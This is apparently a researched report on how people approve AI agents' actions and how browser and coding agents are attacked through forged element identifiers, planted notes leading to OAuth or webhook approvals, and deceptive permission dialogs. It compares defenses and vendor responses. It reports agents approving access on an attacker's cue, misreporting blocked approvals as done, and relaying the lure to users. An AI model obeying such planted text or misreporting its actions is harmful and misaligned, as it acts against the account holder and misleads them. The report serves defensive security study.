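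The prototype did little in the other two tests because the approved command stayed the same. In the Git test, the user had approved saving a set of changes under the label "wip". The project had a hook, a script that Git runs automatically, which added every changed file before saving. The command text matched the approval exactly, but the command also saved a file that the user had not meant to save. The prototype stopped only one run, which had a second command attached.

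A separate test replaced the program behind `cat`, a command that displays a file. In all 20 runs, the replacement also wrote to another file. Wang did not replay this test with the prototype, but a hash of the command's text could not have detected the change.

A harness could add the hook and the program file to the hash, but it would then need to find everything else the command depends on, including other scripts, configuration files and anything the command downloads while running. A sandbox can limit the damage without identifying these dependencies. For example, if the user has approved only reading, the sandbox can block the altered `cat` from writing to any file.

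## Confirmation and consent in browser agents

A sandbox can limit what a coding agent does to a developer's files, but it helps less with a browser agent, because most of that agent's actions take effect on other companies' servers, in the user's name. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request to identify the user. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie, so the site handles its requests as if the account holder had made them.

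The same-origin policy in browsers normally prevents a script on one site from reading pages on another. An agent carries information across this boundary when it reads a page on one site and then acts on another. A stranger's comment on a public page can therefore influence what the agent does in the user's accounts.

### When current products ask

OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier browsing product, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, and now directs people to ChatGPT Work. Its cloud browser runs on a remote computer and has none of the sign-ins from the user's own browser. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the user signs in to each site through a separate form, which keeps the password from the model. The session then stays open for later tasks until it expires. The other products in the table work in the user's own browser, where the user is already signed in to many accounts.

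| Product | Session | What it asks about by default | What it should still ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Separate | Each new website | Actions that are hard to reverse or create a financial, legal or account commitment |
| Codex extension for Chrome | User's own | Each new website | Use of the browsing history |
| Claude in Chrome, Cowork side panel | User's own | Actions that its safety check refers to the user | Granting authorizations, changing permission settings, entering sensitive information |
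| Gemini in Chrome | User's own | The plan for each task | Sending messages, changing data, submitting forms, scheduling events, opening sensitive financial or health sites |

When users permit an agent to use a website, they learn little about what it will do there. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a prompt that identifies only the site's host, such as example.com. The user can allow that host permanently. For the cloud browser, OpenAI separates website access from approval of consequential actions, which ChatGPT requests in the chat.

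Claude in Chrome has three modes. In the manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In the automatic mode, which is the default in the Cowork side panel, Claude reviews each action for safety and asks only when needed. The third mode skips approvals, and nothing checks the actions automatically. Yet Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also states that, in every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to grant authorizations. Both statements can be true if the model itself follows the permission rule, but the rule then depends on the model's reliability.

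The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold's researchers gave a flaw that let other extensions start Claude tasks a rating of 7.7 out of 10 with the approval box in place and 9.6 with approvals off, which is one estimate of how much an approval step matters. However, a LayerX researcher reported evading user confirmation in Claude's extension, according to CyberScoop.

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists the steps for which Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains the cautious wording. Chrome checks site addresses against a fixed list to decide when to ask about banking and medical sites. It also asks for permission before Gemini signs in with a saved password, although users can allow automatic sign-in to particular sites. But before purchases, messages and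 other consequential actions, the agent "will try to pause", which it can do only if software recognizes the action as consequential.

Confirmation matters more when the user isn't watching the agent. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a "Watch Mode" in the old ChatGPT agent that paused work on sensitive sites if the user left the tab. The cloud browser can keep working after the user has closed the computer, so a confirmation request may be all the user sees of the task before it ends.

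### A harmless button that buys something

An agent that misidentifies a button cannot accurately tell the user what pressing it will do. Choi and colleagues exploited this weakness in Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser.

In these agents, software reduces a web page to a list of its text, links and buttons, and gives the model this list instead of the page's full code. The software gives each item an identifier and keeps a private map from the identifiers to the real items on the page. To press a button, the model returns the button's identifier, and the software looks it up in the map and clicks the button.

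Suppose that a browser agent's model reads a numbered list of the elements on a shopping page, and "Buy Now" is item 3. An attacker posts a product review containing text that looks like a list entry for a "Read More" button, also numbered 3. When the user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model mistakes the planted text for a real entry and selects item 3 to read the rest of the review. The software then presses "Buy Now".

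The attacker never touches the real button or the map. All three agents numbered items in order, so the attacker could predict the number. Antigravity also used screen positions, which the researchers could forge too.

Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before the click, but the dialog showed only that Claude wanted to click on the website, without identifying the button or giving a reason. The dialog therefore failed the first condition for a meaningful approval, because it omitted the most important fact. A user who had asked for a summary of reviews would expect some clicks on that site and could not distinguish this one from the others.

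Adding the model's own description would have made the dialog worse, because the model would have described a "Read More" button. The software could look up the identifier before asking for approval and show the label of the button it refers to, much as it can resolve a symbolic link before asking about a write. The label would be reliable here because the attacker controls a review but not the shop's buttons.

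Automatic checks also depend on where their information comes from. Chrome has a second model, which Parker calls a User Alignment Critic, that compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, so web content can't mislead it directly. It could catch a disguised purchase if the metadata came from the real button, but probably not if the metadata came from the deceived model. Choi and colleagues did not test Gemini in Chrome. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases in any mode, but the model may still make one unintentionally if it has misidentified the button.

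#### Why random identifiers worked

The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas gave each item a random identifier when the agent ran. The attacker has to write the review before then and cannot know which identifier "Buy Now" will get. The example that Choi and colleagues print ends in eight characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. If Atlas draws them evenly, there are

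16⁸ ≈ 4.3 billion

possible endings, so even a review with thousands of guesses would almost certainly miss.

The researchers also tested random identifiers on six models outside any product. The attack never worked when the forged entry had an old-style number or a wrong random code, but it succeeded 60% to 100% of the time with the correct code. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded 73.3% of the time with the correct code, compared with 33.3% when the identifiers were ordinary numbers, perhaps because a matching code made the forged entry look more genuine. The protection depends entirely on keeping the identifiers secret, since random identifiers did not make the models better at spotting forgeries.

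Removing brackets and similar characters reduced accuracy on web pages, as it had on JSON records, and attack success rates were still as high as 26.7%.

OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI's user guides for the replacement browsers do not cover how those browsers identify items on a page.

### The confused deputy

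Random identifiers prevent a forged entry from leading to a real button, but they do not help when a page openly tells the agent to press one, the attack Hossen studied. Hossen's analysis starts from the confused deputy problem, which Hardy described in 1988.

Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a billing file, and it let users name the file for its output. A user could make the compiler overwrite the billing file by naming it, because nothing checked whether the compiler's permission was meant to cover a file the user chose.

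A browser agent acts with the authority of the user's signed-in session, and the page it is reading can determine what it approves. Hossen explains why websites' existing defenses against related attacks don't apply. In cross-site request forgery, one website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is signed in. Sites prevent this by accepting only requests that come through their own forms, but an agent opens and submits the genuine form. OAuth providers must keep their consent screens from appearing inside disguised pages, but that doesn't help either, because an agent opens the screen directly.

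### A note that led agents to approve access

Hossen built a test service with two kinds of lasting access. In the test of the first kind, the agent's task was to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. The attacker had added a two-sentence note that described an access review as an unfinished step and linked to it. The link led to a consent page on another site, where an application called Billing Export Helper requested access to an account called Billing Workspace. The page had only one button, labeled "Approve access".

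The second test used a webhook, a web address where a service automatically sends notices of events. The user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the attacker's note listed an outside address to register. The user had delegated the setup but had not chosen where the account's billing events should go.

In June 2026, the agents used the open-source framework browser-use with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. Without a defense, they completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs, of which 53 were consent approvals and 20 were webhook registrations. In one example, GPT-5.5 reported the approval to the user as progress on the task.

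The consent page gave the agents some warning. It showed the requested permission as a code containing the word "privileged", and one version included an instruction to review the application, account and code before approving. Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved in all ten runs on that version. When Hossen replaced the attacker's note with a harmless one, none of 92 runs sent a request, which shows that the attacker's note caused the approvals.

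#### How far the 73 runs generalize

The 73 runs are mostly repetitions of the same few situations. Each combination of model, scenario and page had 5 to 10 runs, and each scenario used one note. For a group in which all n runs succeeded, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the success rate p at which that result would have had a 2.5% chance:

pⁿ = 0.025.

This gives 69.2% for ten runs and 47.8% for five. Even these intervals describe only how much results vary when the same model is run on the same page again, and don't account for other wordings or websites.

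Results vary more on a second version of the pages, which labeled the parties' roles. GPT-5.4 approved access on those pages in 4 of 10 runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 10. A less direct note in small print worked in 4 of 10 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 on GPT-5.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for 55 of the 73 runs in the main result, so a prominent, direct note might succeed less often against larger or newer models.

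The service was simulated on one computer. It had no login, asked for no password or other confirmation at the approval step, and issued no working access token. The agents' instructions did not mention security, and no person had to confirm any action. Gemini in Chrome checks whether a new site is relevant to the task, and Claude in Chrome is supposed to ask before granting an authorization. The experiment had neither safeguard, so it shows why those products need one outside the model's judgment about the page, but not how often they would approve such a request.

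#### Telling the model the policy

In Hossen's test, explicit instructions did not reliably stop Claude Haiku 4.5 from approving access during attacks. The instructions said that page text was untrusted, that only the user's task could authorize access, and that the agent should refuse unrelated approvals and finish the rest of the task. It still approved access in 7 of 10 attack runs and sent no request in the other three. It also failed to complete one of ten approvals the user had asked for.

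With the same instruction, far fewer attacks succeeded on the labeled pages (1 of 10). Those pages used terms such as "OAuth consent", and their code and addresses labeled the untrusted note and the parties' roles. If the instruction worked equally well on both versions, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The versions differed in several ways, so the comparison does not identify the cause, but the model probably relied on labels that an attacker would not provide. Tests with such labels can therefore make a defense look stronger than it is.

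### The authority envelope gate

Hossen's remedy moves the decision from the model to the service that receives the request. Before the agent starts, the service gets a list of what the user's task authorizes, called the authority envelope. For access requests, each entry names the application and the account. For webhooks, it gives the exact address. If E is the envelope and r is a request, the service completes r only if

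r ∈ E,

meaning that r is on the list. A task that asks only for a summary has an empty envelope, so the service rejects every access request made during it. Text on a page can change the request that the agent sends, but it cannot change the list.

Hossen also tested whether the gate could let legitimate requests through, using tasks in which the user named the application and account, or the webhook address. In a near-miss task, the user authorized access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace.

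| Task and page | Completed without the gate | Completed with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's note, action not authorized | 73 of 73 | 0 of 70 |
| Action named in the user's task | 19 of 19 | 73 of 73 |
| User's task names a different account | Not tested | 0 of 13 |
| Harmless note, action not authorized | 0 of 19 | 0 of 73 |

The agents followed the attacker's note just as readily with the gate in place. They sent an unauthorized request in all 70 gated attack runs and often tried again after a rejection. The service rejected all 103 requests.

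That result follows almost entirely from the design. The envelope was empty in every attack, and the gated address was the only way to complete the action, so a working gate had to reject every attack. The 73 authorized runs are more informative because they rule out a gate that always refuses, which would have scored just as well on the attacks.

The near miss tested whether the gate compared enough detail. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve access to the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate stopped it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and sent no request. An envelope that named only the application would have let Claude Haiku 4.5's requests through.

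#### What a real deployment would need

The hardest part still missing is a reliable way to produce the envelope. The test used either a list written in advance or a program that recognized two fixed forms of task and returned an empty envelope for anything else. People phrase requests in many other ways, and software that interprets them will sometimes block actions the user wanted or permit actions the user didn't want. Hossen did not measure how often this happens.

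The user would also have to give more specific instructions. "Complete any pending setup tasks" doesn't include a webhook address, so the gate would reject a legitimate address from the guide as well as an attacker's. The user could repeat the task with the address included, but a user who copied it from the same page without checking would authorize the attacker's address.

The service must be able to detect that an agent is driving the session and receive the envelope through a channel that web pages cannot influence. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser already signs its requests so websites can verify that they come from ChatGPT. This identifies the agent, but the website would still need a trustworthy statement of the user's task. The easiest place to start is an organization that runs agents on its own applications, because it controls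 both the agent and the application.

The envelope must also name the permissions requested. In the test, the service held one fixed set of permissions for each request and did not compare it with the task. A real OAuth application chooses which permissions to request, so an attacker's application, or a careless legitimate one, could request far more than the task requires. Every other route to the same access also needs a gate, or a page could direct the agent to an ungated route.

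For webhooks, the agent's browser or an intermediary server could do the comparison, because the outgoing request contains the full address. Access approvals are harder to check in either place, because the service holds the record of which application and account each approval concerns.

### When the agent's summary becomes the lure

Blocking the request did not remove the attacker's instruction from the agent's context. In 49 of the 53 gated consent attacks, the agent told the user in its final answer to approve the access review as a next step, usually in the note's wording. In two others, the agent said that it had approved the access, although the service had refused. The agent did not tell the user in any final answer that the instruction was outside the task.

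A user who follows this advice opens a genuine consent page and presses the button themselves. The gate is meant to stop an agent from choosing what to approve, but here the account holder chooses. The attack becomes consent phishing, except that the lure comes from the user's own assistant in answer to the user's question, which makes it more believable than an unexpected email. Hossen did not test whether people would follow the advice.

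The wording of the rejection seems to have affected how the agent reported it. The webhook service told the agent that it could not add the address, and every final answer in those gated attacks reported that the registration had failed. The consent service said only that the agent could not complete the review, which made the review look unfinished. A clearer message might have made the summaries more accurate, but Hossen recommends that the user learn of the service's decision directly rather than from the agent. A notice that the service had blocked Billing Export Helper from gaining access to Billing Workspace would contradict the summary's advice before the user acted on it.

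Current products can pass a blocked action to the user in a similar way. According to Parker, Chrome's agent can return control to the user if the alignment critic keeps rejecting its proposals. In its automatic mode, Claude in Chrome asks for permission at each step after repeated blocks, and ChatGPT asks the user to take over the cloud browser when it gets stuck. These responses are reasonable when the software has made a mistake. During an attack, however, the user has to decide on an action that a safeguard has just stopped, and the on-screen explanation may come from the model that the attacker misled. The handover message should therefore state which safeguard blocked the action and why, in text that the agent did not write.

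## How carefully people read approval requests

A clear handover message helps only if the person reads it, and research on older permission systems gives reason to doubt that people will. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and had trouble understanding them. Vance and colleagues (2018) used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to study habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that showing people a prompt does not ensure they understand it.

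### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported 93% in March 2026.

Even careful reviewers could have such a high approval rate, because most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more critically than commands. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a routine command such as listing files.

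Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every command that starts a Python or Node program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

New users automatically approve all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows as they use it more, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the Anthropic report behind these figures, cautions that part of the increase may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves, because Claude Code asked about every action by default.

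*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents accidentally mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. Automatic approval was a factor in 80, and prompts that did not explain a command's effect on files were a factor in 31. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. These reports show how approval fails but not how often, because nobody counted the requests that people handled well.

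### What developers say they do

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore poor evidence that a developer also checks what an agent does while writing the code.

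The 61% includes everyone who often skips close review for at least one of seven types of action. For any single type, the share of all respondents ranged from 21% for reading passwords, keys and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. The 36% figure is more worrying for prompt injection, because an agent can pick up an attacker's text and send out stolen data through these connections.

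Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to sensitive files and data, or changes to deployment settings without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review requests less closely and did not make up for it with other safeguards.

Developers who knew about the risks were more likely to approve agents' actions without close review. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

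This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because the comparison group had only 46 people and it's unclear from the survey whether the awareness or the habit came first. Some experienced developers may also have shifted their attention from approving actions to watching the agent work. Of all respondents, 57% said they monitored the agent's output and intervened when needed, and Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often.

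The survey relied on people's own descriptions of their habits. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. This probably improved the data but may have excluded some genuine respondents who answered quickly. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review can also be reasonable.

#### What people look at

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others about the patterns found in those interviews. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions could choose more than one description of their habits.

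| Reported habit | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Some of these habits would help against a crude attack. But checking the file name would not have exposed the GhostApproval links, and focusing on the title is risky when an attacker can influence it.

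In addition, 76.6% of people said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Two-thirds said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. Checking whether a request fits the task would catch a careless injection that makes an agent working on a login page ask for tax records, but it would not catch a request prompted by a forged maintainer's comment, because that request matches the task.

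Of all respondents, 67.0% said they checked an agent's reasoning, logs or record of steps when reviewing its work, but 42.1% of those asked said they sometimes cut these checks short because of time, fatigue or too much information.

The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented. Some of the 70.1% who said they paid close attention to permissions may also have overstated how careful they are. Researchers have to show people bad requests to find out whether they notice them.

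### What people approved in experiments

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them. The approval prompts described every action honestly and in plain language.

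Each person in one group of 34 had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. In a second group of 44, a language model automatically let eight necessary actions through and referred to the person the other ten, including all seven unrequested actions.

| Unrequested action | Approved by people who saw 18 prompts | Approved by people who saw 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% |
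| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% |

The first group approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions, while about 94% of the necessary ones went ahead. These people were clearly reading the requests, spending an average of about eight seconds on each. They may have approved some unrequested actions because they wanted them, not by mistake. A traveler might welcome a call to the airport, for example. Excluding that call, the group approved 32.4% of the unrequested actions.

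Seeing fewer prompts did not make the second group more selective. This is evidence against the idea that fatigue explains most bad approvals, but it is weak because even 18 prompts are few compared with the number in a day of coding. The second group may also have assumed that the model had already removed anything dangerous.

A third group could set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. The comparison with the other groups is imperfect because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. Still, it suggests that people who want an agent to ask them may not refuse many of its requests.

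#### An openly dangerous command

Anthropic's own experiment was closer to an attack. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, in which a model, rather than the user, reviews actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

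The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad approval, and some may have reasonably assumed nothing there could do harm. People protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026, which gives it an interest in the comparison.

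Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that auto mode resists prompt injection.

The command was visibly dangerous, so the experiment measures whether people act on a warning sign they can see, which they must do before they can catch a disguised one. It does not measure how much harder padding or a false description would make the task.

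#### Deceptive agents without approval dialogs

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied deception directly, but in the agent's work rather than in its requests for approval. In the study, 303 people completed tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé made a hiring assistant favor a particular candidate. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

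With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% of people noticed a problem. A reminder beside every response raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted people when the output was suspicious raised it to 25.0%. Far fewer could explain the problem, and in the general-warning group only 2.7% correctly described the attack.

The alerts helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. In a web search task, the share who noticed rose from 9.8% with the general warning to 50% with the alert. In an email task, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Resolved file paths and links to original comments might make approval requests easier to check.

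Technical expertise did not protect people in a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package. None of the technical professionals noticed a problem, compared with 8.1% of the other participants. Differences this small may be due to chance. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of sizes for its three warning groups. The experimenters could show the interrupting alert at the right moment because they knew where the attack was, whereas a real product would first have to detect it.

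### Whether people become less careful

A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop could reflect habituation, but each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

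Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed the same people over time, although they studied code review rather than approval prompts. They examined 11,429 reviews in which 400 people on GitHub assessed pull requests from coding agents over about seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote an average of 1.01 comments on the code per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews, but only 0.79 in the latest tenth.

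The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it sensible. Yu and colleagues didn't measure its quality directly. They argue for habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, and because approval rates for human-written pull requests fell in the same projects. But better code also needs fewer comments, so the results fit either explanation.

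### The chance of missing a forged dialog

No published controlled experiment appears to have shown people forged agent dialogs and counted how many they detected. Surveys of habits do not measure detection, and Checkmarx's informal test on developers had no comparison group.

A useful experiment would show people the same harmful command during work they cared about, randomly using either an honest dialog or a forged one. The difference in refusal rates would show how much the forgery mattered. The experiment would also need harmless requests, because otherwise someone who refused everything would appear to recognize every harmful command.

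Until someone measures the detection rate, a calculation can show how much depends on it. Suppose that a person spots each forged dialog with probability q and approves every one they miss. If each outcome is independent of the others, the chance of spotting all n forged dialogs is qⁿ, and the chance of approving at least one is

1 − qⁿ.

If a person catches 90% of forgeries (q = 0.9) and sees ten of them (n = 10), the chance that they approve at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

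| Chance of spotting each forgery | Approves at least one of 1 | At least one of 5 | At least one of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 96.9% | 99.9% |

These values of q are only illustrative. If people caught forged dialogs at the same rate that Anthropic's testers refused an openly dangerous command, a single forgery would succeed about 86% of the time.

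The formula also assumes that the attacker gets all n attempts. Someone who spots the first forgery may delete the project, so the attacker may get only one attempt, with a 10% chance of success when q is 0.9. Ten attempts are more realistic when the attacker plants the same text where ten different developers will find it.

Independence can fail too. Suppose that half of those developers always work on projects they know well and spot every forgery, while the other half spot 80%. The average is still 90%. If one developer from this population faces ten forgeries, the chance of approving at least one is

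½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45%,

which is lower than 65% because the failures are concentrated in half the population. The expected number of approvals is one in both cases, so the attacker gains as much on average from fewer victims.

Fatigue increases the risk. If a person spots 90% of the first five forgeries but only 80% of the next five, the chance of approving at least one of the ten rises to about 81%. Honest dialogs matter too, although n counts only forged ones, because each routine request may make the person less attentive to the next. A stricter checker that raises more prompts could therefore lower q, the person's chance of spotting a forgery, even while catching more attacks itself.

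## Whether a misleading dialog counts as a vulnerability

Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that was plainly visible, so vendors can't rely on people to catch a disguised one. Vendors usually decide whether they have to act when an outside researcher reports an attack. They compare the report with their threat model, the set of attacks they intend the product to withstand. If they accept the report, they normally fix the flaw and often publish a CVE number, which customers can use to look up the unsafe versions. They may still change the product after rejecting a report, but users may then never learn that they need to update.

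### Consent and responsibility

Anthropic has given the most detailed argument that users are responsible. When Checkmarx reported the file-name flaw in Claude Code in August 2025, Anthropic replied that the user could have refused the command, and asked to be told of any way to run code without a confirmation prompt. Checkmarx then reported the padded dialog, which Anthropic also placed outside its threat model, saying that users must review every permission prompt carefully, "including scrolling up to see the entire prompt".

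Anthropic's second argument in its reply to Wiz on GhostApproval was that its threat model does not cover a user who trusts a folder containing a malicious link and then approves an edit there. Claude Code requires users to confirm that they trust a folder before it starts work in it.

Vendors have a good reason not to count actions the user approved as vulnerabilities. A coding agent has to run powerful commands when its user wants them, and it can't tell from a click whether someone deceived the user. If every regretted approval counted as a flaw, the vendor would be responsible for any command a stranger could persuade a developer to approve.

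Checkmarx disagrees with the policy but calls it consistent and clear. Anthropic's response to another link flaw supports that description. Claude Code would read a file through a symbolic link even when the user had forbidden it to read that file, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6850 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* (2026). Anthropic fixed the flaw, which GitLab lists as CVE-2026-25724, and thanked the person who reported it.

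Adversa AI and Wiz argue that approval based on false information is not consent. Adversa AI says informed consent requires the user to know what the action will really do and to have enough context to judge the risk. Wiz makes its argument about GhostApproval, where the dialog hid the real target of an edit. SecurityWeek's *‘SymJack’ Attack Turns AI Coding Agents Into Supply Chain Attack Delivery Systems* takes a position in between, saying that SymJack is not a bug in the agents, which only follow instructions, but that users see nothing that would make them refuse.

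### How the vendors responded

Adversa AI does not give the dates of its SymJack reports, so the table uses the date of publication.

| Vendor and product | Attack and date | Vendor's reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Lies-in-the-Loop, reported 28 August 2025 | The user must read the whole prompt | Closed as outside the threat model |
| Microsoft, Copilot Chat | Markdown in the dialog, reported 15 October 2025 | Needs unusual user actions, and users should trust the code they run | Closed without a fix on 4 November 2025 |
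| Anthropic, Claude Code | GhostApproval, reported 14 February 2026 | The user trusted the folder and approved the edit | Closed; Wiz confirms warnings from version 2.1.173 |
| Google, Antigravity | GhostApproval, reported 26 February 2026 | Accepted | Fixed on 22 May 2026; CVE under consideration on 8 July |
| Cursor | GhostApproval, reported 27 February 2026 | Accepted | Fixed in version 3.0; CVE-2026-50549 |
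| AWS, Amazon Q Developer | GhostApproval, reported 5 March 2026 | Accepted | Fixed on 27 May 2026; CVE-2026-12958 |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | SymJack, published 26 May 2026 | Its reporting program excludes links used to get past prompts, and the user trusted the folder | Rejected; partly fixed in version 2.1.129 |
| Google, Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI | SymJack, published 26 May 2026 | Users attack themselves, and approval works as intended | Declined |
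| Cursor, command-line agent | SymJack, published 26 May 2026 | Duplicate of an earlier link report | Declined |
| OpenAI, Codex CLI | SymJack, added 27 May 2026 | Theoretical, and the user approves the copy | Closed as a false positive |

Four other vendors had not taken a clear position. xAI and GitHub had not answered Adversa AI by 27 May. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged Wiz's reports but had not announced a fix by 8 July.

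Google's two decisions are hard to reconcile. Both attacks used a link to hide where a write would really go, but Google fixed one and declined to fix the other. The one it fixed involved Antigravity's own file edits, while the other involved a shell command that the dialog showed word for word. Google may have considered that difference important, but neither research team reports that Google gave this reason. Google described SymJack as users attacking themselves, which is a weak argument because a stranger planted the link and the instructions.

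Adversa AI compares Google's refusal with the early response to ClickFix, a trick that gets people to run an attacker's commands. The security industry first dismissed ClickFix and now considers it a serious threat. This shows that an attack can be dangerous even if the victim takes the last step, but it doesn't show that the program running the command is defective.

OpenAI's first reason is also weak, because Adversa AI had carried out the attack on Codex CLI. OpenAI's second reason is the same as Anthropic's.

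Microsoft's refusal is limited evidence of how it views misleading dialogs. In its full reply, which Checkmarx published, Microsoft also said that the behavior did not reproduce reliably and that Copilot Chat displays warnings. In that test, the false formatting appeared only after the user had answered, so Microsoft did not have to decide whether a dialog that deceived users before they answered was a vulnerability. It passed the observation to its engineers as a possible improvement.

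Cursor had first rejected a report about the same CVE. Cato Networks (2026) submitted its findings on 19 February 2026, and four days later Cursor replied that its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers. Cato Networks escalated to the security team, which reopened the reports. Version 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed the link flaw. A rejection can therefore reflect the judgment of whoever first reads a report rather than a settled company position.

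#### What the CVE numbers establish

Wiz writes that most vendors chose to treat GhostApproval as a vulnerability and fix it. According to its table, three of the six vendors had fixed it, and two more had fixes in progress.

The published CVE records also describe a narrower problem than a misleading dialog. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) classifies Amazon's flaw as following a symbolic link. NVD classifies Cursor's flaw in nearly the same way and describes a write that happens without approval. A vendor can accept that its agent should not have written outside the project without accepting that it must correct what the user saw.

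AWS's decisions weaken the argument from folder trust. AWS issued CVE-2026-12957 for a flaw that worked only after the user had trusted a malicious project, and still called the flaw a failure to enforce a trust boundary.

### When Claude Code began to warn about links

Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, while Anthropic says its warning shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that the warning came from an internal review and that an earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

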